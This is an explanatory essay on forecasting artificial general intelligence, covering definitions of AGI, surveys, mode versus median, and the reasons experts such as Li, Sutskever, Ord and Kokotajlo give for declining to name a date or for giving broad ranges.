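# Open-mindedness about AI timelines, and why experts avoid firm predictions of general AI

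## What a prediction of general AI has to specify

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Most timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI), which roughly means AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, and some say it already has. They also disagree about whether anyone can usefully estimate the date.

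The systems at issue are foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data, such as much of the text on the internet, and then adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the most familiar example. Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. European law has a similar category, the "general-purpose AI model". The European Commission's definition, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces, gives a sense of the size. It requires that the model generate language, images or video and that its training have used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations.

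Scaling means improving models by using more computation, data and parameters. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) recounts a well-known result from 2020, when researchers found that a language model with 175 billion parameters could pick up a new task from a few examples. Developers are still scaling. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 processors in its largest training run so far. Scaling appeals to forecasters because computation and spending are measurable, and performance has risen fairly regularly with them.

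People ask for timelines because they have decisions to make. Legislators want to know how long they have to write rules, and on 30 September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who publishes dated forecasts with the AI Futures Project, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Investors must decide where to put their capital. Safety researchers must choose between work that helps within a year or two and work that needs a decade. Timelines also bear on career choices such as whether to write a book, which the philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, estimates takes about five years from planning to real impact. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes policy wargames from 2024 in which players' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much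 warning they expected.

A useful forecast of general AI needs a defined event, a probability and a date. "AGI is coming soon" has none of them. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave all three when he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He thought high-certainty forecasts on the matter were impossible, but his estimate was definite enough to help set the priorities of a large philanthropic funder.

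A prediction of general AI needs both a date and a probability, and a forecaster can fix either one and estimate the other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Half received fixed probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and gave years, and the other half received fixed years and gave probabilities. Some forecasts also depend on a condition that people tend to leave out when they repeat the forecast. One of the survey's main questions included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so a war that halted research would not make the answers wrong.

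### Four versions of the event

Defining the event is the hard part of specifying a prediction of general AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues use the level of top experts as their standard, Grace and colleagues asked about two other milestones, and Karnofsky defined his event by its effects.

| Event | What has to be true | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| AGI as top-human performance | AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Ability |
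| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Ability |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Ability |
| Transformative AI | AI brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Impact |

Even the label "high-level machine intelligence" has two meanings. In an older survey, which Karnofsky cites, it meant AI that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The later definition requires AI to be able to do every task. Two forecasts that use the label may therefore be about quite different machines.

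The 50% date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, which is defined by tasks, and 2116 for full automation of labour, which is defined by occupations. The gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain it. One possibility they raise is that some respondents read adoption into the question about occupations anyway. Sarma and colleagues do the same when they describe full automation as requiring economic deployment, although the question as worded is about ability.

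Transformative AI differs from the other terms because Karnofsky's basic definition depends on a system's effects, so a machine sitting unused in a laboratory could never meet it. (He added a more detailed definition that is partly about ability, since a system would qualify if it could do the work behind most full-time jobs of 2016 at about the cost of hiring people.) Transformative AI also doesn't have to be general, as a system that greatly sped up science but was poor at much else could be enough. This flexibility makes the term vague. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) criticizes its inconsistent use, with some writers applying it to changes on the scale of electricity and others to something far more drastic.

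A capability can exist decades before it has a large effect on society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so electrification may be a poor guide to how long AI will take. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

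### Whether it has already happened

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who concluded that current language models already are AGI. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, sets out their reasoning. They argue that general intelligence need not be perfect, since people make mistakes even in their own specialities, and need not cover everything, since no person can do every mental task. It also doesn't have to resemble a human mind or exceed one. They rank the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, and in a 2025 Turing test the judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. Next comes expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery,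 which few humans ever achieve. They credit the models with the first two tiers and argue that nobody requires the third of a person.

They also answer objections by comparing models with people. Models confidently state falsehoods, but people have false memories too. Models lack bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

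If the yardstick is an individual human, the top-expert standard in the table is too high, because no individual meets it. That is a fair reason to reject the standard as a definition of general intelligence, but a weaker reason for a forecaster to drop it. The forecaster may care mainly about how much a machine would change, and one that equals every expert at once would change far more than one that equals a single educated adult.

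Choosing a yardstick does not settle the matter either. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, also compares AI with a well-educated adult, but scores it separately in ten areas of cognition drawn from psychometrics. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%, with severe weakness in storing long-term memories. Particular gaps lower a model's score under this definition, whereas Chen's group accepts them if the model is broadly competent.

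The argument intensified with the release of GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, who wrote that "AGI has arrived." It also reports that Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

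The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. When it could keep that reasoning, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Although Astra had passed the foundation's own test, the foundation declined to call it AGI, because the games are closed-ended, unlike the world.

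Other disagreements are about what "general" means in AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate, so in his view AGI arrived with them. Joscha Bach, who helped to establish AGI as a research field, answers that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. George Musser reports both views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Forecasting a date for AGI also presupposes that AGI is possible, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) denies, arguing that mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that would have to be reproduced.

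*Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that many definitions of AGI come from the firms that sell the models, and that a firm's definition tends to include the features of its latest product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Some of the disagreement is about facts rather than definitions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for language models, accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the system looked impressive. But he questioned whether its abilities would hold up in open-ended, real-world tasks, which is a question people can test.

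### Why the boundary matters more now

Vagueness about what counts as AGI did little harm while AGI seemed remote. In his Forethought essay, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see the cloud and sensibly pack ropes for it, but once the mist thickens around them, they cannot tell which step took them into the cloud.

For example, suppose AI will meet a lenient definition of "AGI" four years before a strict one. If the lenient definition is still 40 years from being met, the choice of definition changes a forecast from 40 years to 44, which is far less than the other uncertainties. When AI has just met the lenient definition, the same choice changes the forecast from "now" to "in four years". A forecast made in 2026 therefore needs a much more exact definition than one made in 1990 did.

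### What "AGI in two years" can mean

Suppose next that the event is settled, and that an invented forecaster, writing at the end of 2026, spreads her probability like this:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 10% | 50% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 70% |
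| 2036–2045 | 20% (2% a year) | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | – |

The mode is the most likely year, here 2028. The median is the date by which she thinks arrival is 50% likely, here the end of 2030. The 80% interval runs from the end of 2027, by which she thinks arrival is 10% likely, to the end of 2045, by which she thinks it is 90% likely.

A forecaster whose single most likely year for AGI (her mode) is 2028 can truthfully say that it is most likely to come "in two years", even if she sees only a 28% chance of it arriving by the end of 2028. A listener who takes "two years" as her median will think she gives it a 50% chance by then. Many people also say "two years" to mean only that AGI could possibly arrive that soon.

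Her median will also move even if she doesn't change her mind. If 2027 and 2028 pass without AGI and she learns nothing else, she removes those two years and rescales the remaining 72% to 100%. The new median is the point where the probabilities from 2029 onward add up to 36%, half of the remaining 72%. In her table that is the middle of 2034, three and a half years later than her original median.

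Some newspapers have confused the mode of a forecast, the single most likely year, with its median. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, became known as a prediction for 2027. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecasters complain that several newspapers compared their old mode with newer figures based on medians, and so misstated how far their views had moved. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030 in the nine months after the scenario was published. The forecasters accept some of the blame, since they had not reported their old medians prominently. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario followed what its writers thought most likely, and that for timelines one could debate whether that meant the median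 or the mode.

### Three ways to respond

Some experts decline to give a date. Sarma and colleagues review every major forecasting method but offer no timeline of their own, because they think such precision would mislead. Others give a broad distribution, as Ord does for transformative AI, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100. Still others, such as Kokotajlo, publish a dated forecast and revise it in public. The AI Futures Project lists his medians, starting with about 2070 in 2018. His distribution is also broad, with an 80% interval that ran from 2027 to some point after 2050 as of early 2026. He differs from Ord partly in the width of his distribution and partly in his readiness to put forward one date from it and be judged by it.

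## The case for declining to name a date

Researchers who build or study foundation models seldom refuse outright to discuss when general AI will arrive. More often they question the term, describe what is still missing, or give a range so wide that it commits them to little. Fei-Fei Li, Ilya Sutskever and Percy Liang have each found a different way to talk publicly about where the field is going without naming a year.

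### What they said

Li led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of 15 million labelled images that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012. In *The Godmother of AI on jobs, robots & why world models are next* (November 2025), the host of Lenny's Podcast asked her how far away AGI was. She gave no date. She doubted that anyone had ever defined AGI, could not see how it differed from AI, and called it "more a marketing term than a scientific term". The host then avoided the term and asked whether more data and computing power would be enough for a model ten times smarter. Li again gave no date, answering that scaling would still bring plenty of gains but that the field also needed new ideas.

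Sutskever used to decline to name a date for AGI, but now gives a range. He co-authored AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and was OpenAI's chief scientist when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel first interviewed him in 2023. When they discussed how long AGI would take, he said, "I hesitate to give you a number." He also would not estimate AI's share of the economy in 2030. He explained that his error bars were "in log scale", meaning that he might be wrong by a large multiple rather than a few percentage points.

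By November 2025, Sutskever had left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. The company has raised $3 billion, but outsiders know little else about it, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). This time, Patel asked when there would be a system that could learn as well as a human and so become superhuman. Sutskever, who had already said that timelines might turn out to be long, answered "5 to 20" years.

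Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives good reasons for not naming a date, but he shouldn't be counted among those who refuse to, because his colleague Chris Potts never asked him about AGI when interviewing him in *Podcast episode* (2022). Potts asked what would become of the center in 30 years. Liang guessed that researchers would have moved to different methods within 10 years, and that in 30 they would be using different concepts and asking different questions.

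Some of their peers are much more willing to give numbers. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 and expected full AGI within a decade, according to a summary of Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025).

There is some older evidence on how common reticence was among less famous researchers. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had contributed to two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. The interviews were loosely scripted conversations, so Maheen Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers*, had to sort what people said into categories afterwards. They found that 75% expected advanced AI eventually. Within that group, 32% spoke of the next 50 years, 40% of 50 to 200 years and 18% of more than 200.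 Another 28% were very uncertain or gave a very wide range, which is the nearest the categories come to declining. (The figures add up to more than 100% because some people gave more than one answer in the course of a conversation.)

About 20 of the 97 expected advanced AI but would not commit to a period. The script may have affected the others' answers, since they had to picture the world at least 50 years ahead before the questions about timing. Opinion has moved so much since 2022 that the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

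### The target is ill-defined

Sutskever's two interviews with Patel illustrate Li's complaint about the term "AGI". He said in 2023 that an average college undergraduate is an AGI, but in 2025 he said that a human being is not.

In Sutskever's account, people coined "AGI" in reaction to narrow AI, such as chess programs that could beat a world champion but do nothing else. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, then improved models at almost everything at once. Together, the two ideas encouraged people to imagine AGI as a finished system that already knows how to do every job. But people start with a foundation of skills and learn the rest at work, so Sutskever would rather aim for an excellent learner, like a brilliant 15-year-old who could train as a programmer or a doctor. A forecaster who adopts his target has to decide whether to predict when the learner will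 first exist or when it will have learned most jobs.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the Google Brain project, responded to the confusion by proposing a new "Turing-AGI Test." In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), he asked whether this would be the year of AGI and suggested using the test to find out.

Ambiguity is a good reason to reject the question "When will we get AGI?", but not every question about timing, because a forecaster can choose a definition. Once Patel had described a particular kind of system, Sutskever gave his range in a few words. Li still gave no date after the host stopped using the term, so the definition cannot have been her only difficulty.

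Even a careful definition does not remove the problem entirely. Grace and colleagues asked fairly precise survey questions about tasks and occupations, and the answers were still inconsistent with each other.

### Nobody knows which method will reach it

Sutskever says AI researchers tried many ideas from 2012 to 2020 to see what worked, then focused on scaling from about 2020 to 2025. He told Patel that companies loved scaling because its reliable results made it a low-risk way to invest.

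He thinks that period is ending. Computing budgets are already so large that he doubts another hundredfold increase would transform everything. He expects current methods to keep improving and then "peter out" before producing the system he has in mind, which he says nobody knows how to build.

Sutskever thinks current AI lacks reliable generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain part of that, because our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from relatively few examples, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning, which machines could in principle share. He has ideas about what it is but would not discuss them, because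 AI researchers no longer share all their ideas freely.

Liang took a similar view of scaling, based on an earlier period. He reminded Potts that Google was praising scale long before deep learning. Back then, it meant scaling up methods such as nearest neighbours, which handle a new case by looking up the most similar old ones. More data and computing power amplify whatever method researchers have at the time, and Liang thought the big change had been in the methods.

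Other AI builders disagree about how much is missing. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that the field "never left the age of research". He also rejected the claim by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, that transformers (the design behind current language models) are a dead end. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) summarises the exchange. If the people who run the laboratories cannot agree on whether current methods will lead to general AI, an outsider has reason to distrust a precise date for it.

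But does not knowing the method mean that one can say nothing about the date? Suppose that AGI requires some number of breakthroughs, that these come at random at an average rate of one every eight years, and that AGI follows at once when the last one arrives. The rate is invented, but the arithmetic is instructive:

| Breakthroughs still needed | Chance of AGI within 5 years | Chance of AGI within 20 years |
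|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 92% |
| 2 | 13% | 71% |
| 3 | 3% | 46% |

Moving from one missing idea to three cuts the five-year chance from nearly a half to almost nothing. Nobody knows the right row or the right rate, so a narrow forecast would be hard to defend. But someone who is unsure which row is right can still average them and get a wide spread of dates. So not knowing the method is a strong argument against naming a year, but a much weaker one against giving a range. This may be why Sutskever can say both that nobody knows how to build the system and that it will take 5 to 20 years.

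### Abilities have surprised their own builders

Liang had spent years showing how language models break, yet he said in Imbue's *Percy Liang, Stanford* (2024) that GPT-3 did "way more than I could imagine". If specialists cannot foresee what the next model will do, it seems rash for them to name the year general AI will arrive.

In a more recent case, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) did not yet work and would need another decade. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites this as an example of how abruptly the mood changed. Karpathy had given a date for something much nearer and better defined than AGI, and he still had to rethink it.

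Progress can also be slower than expected. In 2023 Sutskever suggested that language models might be in the same position as Tesla's self-driving software, which looked as though it could do everything but still had a long way to go before it was reliable. A dependable product can come years after a demonstration, in which case a date extrapolated from the demonstration will be too early.

Karpathy and Liang both expected too little of AI, so if anything their experience should make a researcher more willing to consider early dates. People who cite such surprises as a reason not to name a date sometimes go on to conclude that AGI is probably far off, which the surprises don't support. A researcher can also be surprised by a particular ability and still be roughly right about the overall pace, much as an economist may miss which industry will boom and get the growth rate right.

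### Building models is a different skill from forecasting

It is unclear what qualifies anyone to forecast AGI, as Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. Experience building the largest models might help, and so might a good record of forecasting other things, but few people have both. Journalists ask AI developers for dates because developers know the technology, which is only one of these possible qualifications.

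People who build AI may be biased toward early dates. When Sutskever declined to give a number in 2023, one of his reasons was that optimistic people who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. Researchers' views as a group also shift. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the expected date in the 2023 survey was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

A builder's estimate is also hard to check when the reasoning stays private. Sutskever told Patel what he thinks is missing but withheld his idea for supplying it, so a listener cannot tell whether "5 to 20" comes from a staged plan or from a general feeling about how long research takes.

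I think builders should be better than outsiders at predicting the next year, because they see unreleased models and know what their companies will train next. That knowledge helps much less with predicting a date that depends on discoveries nobody has made. The point about skill applies equally to confident scepticism, since a researcher with no special ability to forecast AGI has no special standing to announce that it is 50 years away.

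### Journalists quote a date as a promise

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, normally declines to say when superintelligent AI will arrive. He describes an exception in *Human Compatible* (2019). At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2015, he was speaking under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids listeners to attribute what they hear. When asked for a date, he said, off the record, that superintelligent AI would probably arrive within the lifetime of his children. Within hours the *Daily Telegraph* had published his remark with pictures of Terminator robots and a headline warning of "sociopathic" robots overrunning humanity within a generation.

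Russell's prediction was very vague. He later said he had meant about 80 years, which made him more conservative than most of his colleagues. A newspaper reader would have thought he was predicting a much earlier and more lurid event.

Caveats can get lost even when a forecaster writes the text himself. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for *TIME*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He explains almost immediately that he is not claiming precision, but *TIME*'s one-line description of the essay quotes the 50% and omits the explanation.

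Episodes like these give researchers a practical reason to keep even a reasonable forecast private, since they can expect publishing it to do harm. Reporters will remember the date, and critics will bring it up when the year passes. This happened with *AI 2027*, although it had not promised AGI in 2027.

Vagueness did not protect Russell, which weakens this reason. A headline writer turned "my children's lifetime" into something punchier, and a stated median with an 80% interval would have left less room for that. A researcher could equally conclude from the Davos episode that it is better to publish a careful written forecast and refuse to improvise one on stage.

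### Dates help companies to raise money

Several of the earliest dates come from people who run AI companies. Hastings-Woodhouse lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who was confident of very powerful AI within two to three years, and Hassabis, who predicted AGI in three to five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI claimed his company knew how to build AGI. All three were competing for staff and for enormous amounts of computing power. An early date gives investors reason to think the reward is near and young researchers reason to join now. Scientists who dislike the hype may refuse to name a date simply to avoid adding to it.

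This is a fair reason to discount what a chief executive says, but having a stake in a conclusion doesn't make it false. Early dates also come from people with nothing to sell. Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI and now works for a small research group that doesn't build models.

Reticence can also be profitable. Sutskever's silence about his method protects a company that has raised billions of dollars. Li argues that the next advance beyond language models lies in spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and act in three-dimensional space. Her company, World Labs, builds models for this. In September 2026 the chipmaker AMD announced that it would buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion and make her its chief scientist, as Huxiu reports in *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026). She may well be right, and she was working on vision decades before there was money in it. But like Altman, who thinks general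 AI is nearly finished, she holds a view that suits her business.

University researchers are only partly independent of industry. When Liang described his center as independent, Potts objected that their students take jobs at the big companies, which also fund academic research. Liang agreed that this was on his mind.

### A capability date may settle less than people assume

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a different argument for putting less weight on dates. Bommasani was the lead author of the Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model". The three expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving fast, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

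They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. A hospital that acquires an excellent diagnostic system still has to change its procedures, staffing and rules on who is liable for mistakes. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check, such as a proof or a program, and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, a government that knew the exact date of AGI would still not know most of what it wanted to, including when jobs would change and in which industries.

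Sutskever thinks very rapid economic growth is possible once AI can learn any job, but he told Patel that the speed would be hard to predict because the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds.

The argument works better for benefits than for dangers. Testing a new medicine or rebuilding a factory's production line takes years, but a cyberattack or a laboratory accident can happen without anyone's approval. The date on which a dangerous ability first exists therefore still matters a great deal to people whose job is to prevent such events. Kapoor and his co-authors respond that society should be made more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. But resilience takes time to build, so planners would still like to know how much time they have.

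### Silence sounds like "not soon"

The main objection to declining to name a date is that people take "I don't know" to mean that nothing will happen for a while. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about advanced AI for over two decades, developed this point in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

Yudkowsky began with a psychology experiment from 1968. Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75% went to report it. In groups of three, somebody reported it only 38% of the time. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the figure fell to 10%. Yudkowsky concluded that the main use of a fire alarm is social. People can often see the smoke already, but once the alarm sounds, they know they will not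 look foolish for leaving. He argued that AGI would have no such alarm, because no event before its arrival would make it respectable for everyone to react.

Yudkowsky also argued that experts can be close to a breakthrough without feeling close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for another 50 years, and two years later the brothers flew. At a conference, Yudkowsky heard a panel of well-known AI researchers say that AGI was a long way off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them gave examples, sounding noticeably more tentative than before.

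Wright's mistake shows that an expert's sense of how far off an invention is is worth little, which is Yudkowsky's point. It also shows that a builder who names a date can be wrong, which is a reason to decline. Yudkowsky himself gave no date for AGI in the essay. He objected to people who move from "I cannot say when" to "so there is no need to act yet".

Any plan for AGI implies an assumption about when it might arrive, even if the planner never states one. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrived within five years, but would otherwise be useless. It is worth paying for if the chance of AGI in that period is above 5%. A government that rejects it is acting as if the chance were lower, even if its ministers say they have no view on timelines. If a researcher they consult won't give them a number, they have to rely on their own estimate.

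Irving makes the most urgent version of this complaint. He has worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK institute, and he believes that what people do in the next two to 10 years will decide whether humanity survives. He accepts that several basic questions about AI are unresolved, but he doesn't expect anyone to resolve them in time, so he thinks people must act without the answers. Still, he needed only a loose range of years, not a precise date, to reach this urgent conclusion. The government in the example of the safety measure did not need a precise date either, because it only had to know whether its estimate was above or below 5%.

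### Thresholds in place of dates

That suggests a reply to the objection. A researcher who won't say when AGI will arrive can still say what signs would show it was approaching, and what people should do if they saw them. That advice applies whatever year the signs appear.

In practice, a developer or regulator picks an ability that would be dangerous, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and designs tests for it. It decides beforehand what will follow if a model passes them, such as a ban on releasing the model until certain safeguards are in place. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, took this form. A year earlier, Liang had made a similar suggestion to Potts, that a model should have to meet certain standards before a company could deploy it. He said such standards were normal in other industries and compared them to countries' targets for carbon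 emissions.

Fixing the response in advance is important because a sign on its own may have no effect. The most famous warning sign in AI is the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Li said on Lenny's Podcast that by Turing's standard we now have a thinking machine. Few people were alarmed when machines met that standard, and Ng soon proposed a replacement test. ARC Prize likewise declined to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI after the model passed its test. People may have had good reasons to reinterpret both results, but a sign that they can reinterpret afterwards is close to what Yudkowsky predicted.

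Sutskever is more hopeful about this, and in effect expects the technology itself to set off a fire alarm. He thinks that even most people who work on AI cannot really imagine a much more powerful version of it, and that they will change their behaviour when they see one. He told Patel that AI companies would then become "much more paranoid" about safety, and that governments and the public would want to act. This is why he has come to favour releasing AI in gradual steps.

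Thresholds have technical problems too. A test covers only a tiny part of what a model can do, as Liang stressed about benchmarks in general, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. Potts added the familiar warning that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. A company that loses money whenever a model crosses a threshold has a reason to want models that appear to stay below it.

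Thresholds don't remove the need for forecasting either. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to put in place, but models go from the warning sign to the dangerous ability in 12. The safeguard will arrive six months too late. To set the threshold properly, somebody has to estimate how quickly AI will get from one level to the next. That is still a prediction about timing, but it is much easier than predicting the date of AGI, since it covers a shorter period and starts from models that researchers can examine. A researcher could reasonably decline to name a date for AGI and still owe the public this estimate.

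Irving would not wait for another sign. He thinks the time to pause AI development is now.

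## The case for a broad range of dates

Sutskever gave a range of "5 to 20 years" but didn't say how likely AGI is to arrive within it, or whether it is likelier in year 6 than in year 19, both of which a planner would want to know. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, makes the fullest argument for giving such probabilities and spreading them over a wide range of dates. Ord, who works at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks the usual debate between "short" and "long" timelines is a mistake, and that most people should hold neither.

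### Ord's argument

1. Well-informed people disagree widely about when AI will transform the world.
2. Nobody has good grounds for confidence that their own side sees the matter most clearly.
3. Many people on each side already spread their own probability over decades.
4. So everyone else should spread theirs widely too.

In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of Anthropic's forecast coming true at around 6%. Both camps have moved to earlier dates since ChatGPT came out, so stubbornness doesn't explain why they still disagree.

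Ord argues against siding with one camp by appealing to the idea of epistemic peers, people who are about as able and well informed as oneself. When two peers disagree, each is closer to the truth about half the time, so neither should give the other only a tiny chance of being right. Suppose one expert is 80% sure that AGI will arrive before 2032, and her peer is 80% sure that it will arrive after 2040. An onlooker who can't tell which expert is more reliable should average their probabilities. That gives at least 40% before 2032 and at least 40% after 2040, a much wider spread than either expert's. Ord adds that forecasters come from different fields, and that no individual is well placed to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

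Experts' recorded estimates already span a wide range of dates. Ord cites a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. His main example, though, is Kokotajlo, whom people usually associate with short timelines.

### What "four years" leaves out

Ord works from Kokotajlo's forecast of early 2026 for AI on a par with top experts, which had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential term:

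| Presidential term | Chance of arrival in this term | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| 2029–2033 | 35% | 63% |
| 2033–2037 | 13% | 76% |
| All later terms | 24% | – |

Kokotajlo's forecast is heavily skewed, with the probability of AGI rising from 10% to 50% in about three years and then taking more than twenty to reach 90%. This is partly because computing power and the number of human researchers are expected to grow more slowly in later years, according to a reply on the AI Futures Project blog. If AGI doesn't arrive during the current rapid growth, each further step towards it takes longer, so the remaining probability is spread over many years. Signs of a later arrival could therefore make the forecasters less certain about the date, according to the same reply.

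Someone who asked Kokotajlo for one number in early 2026 might have heard "four years", the time until his median date. Ord thinks almost everyone would take that to mean three to five years. But that window lies inside the 2029–2033 term, so Kokotajlo must have given it less than 35%. The listener would expect something Kokotajlo thought would probably not happen. They also would not learn about the 10% chance of arrival within about a year, for which a government would need emergency plans, or the 10% chance of a wait longer than 25 years.

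Ord imagines a clever policymaker who hears the whole forecast and replies that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord concedes that this undersells the forecast, but he prefers it to "four years". He also thinks that people who quote different parts of the same skewed distribution often seem to disagree when they don't. For example, one person may say that AI could transform the world within a few years and another that 10 to 20 years is more likely, and both are right on Ord's own distribution.

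Kokotajlo has since moved to much earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, puts the chance of such AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

### Ord's own range and the forecasts of 2023

Ord forecasts a more demanding event, the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this event because work on AI safety has to have produced results by then. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years and about a 20% chance within 5 years. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), he kept the same median but said he couldn't rule out a timeline of nine months. Some of the eight-year gap between his median and Kokotajlo's must come from their forecasting different events.

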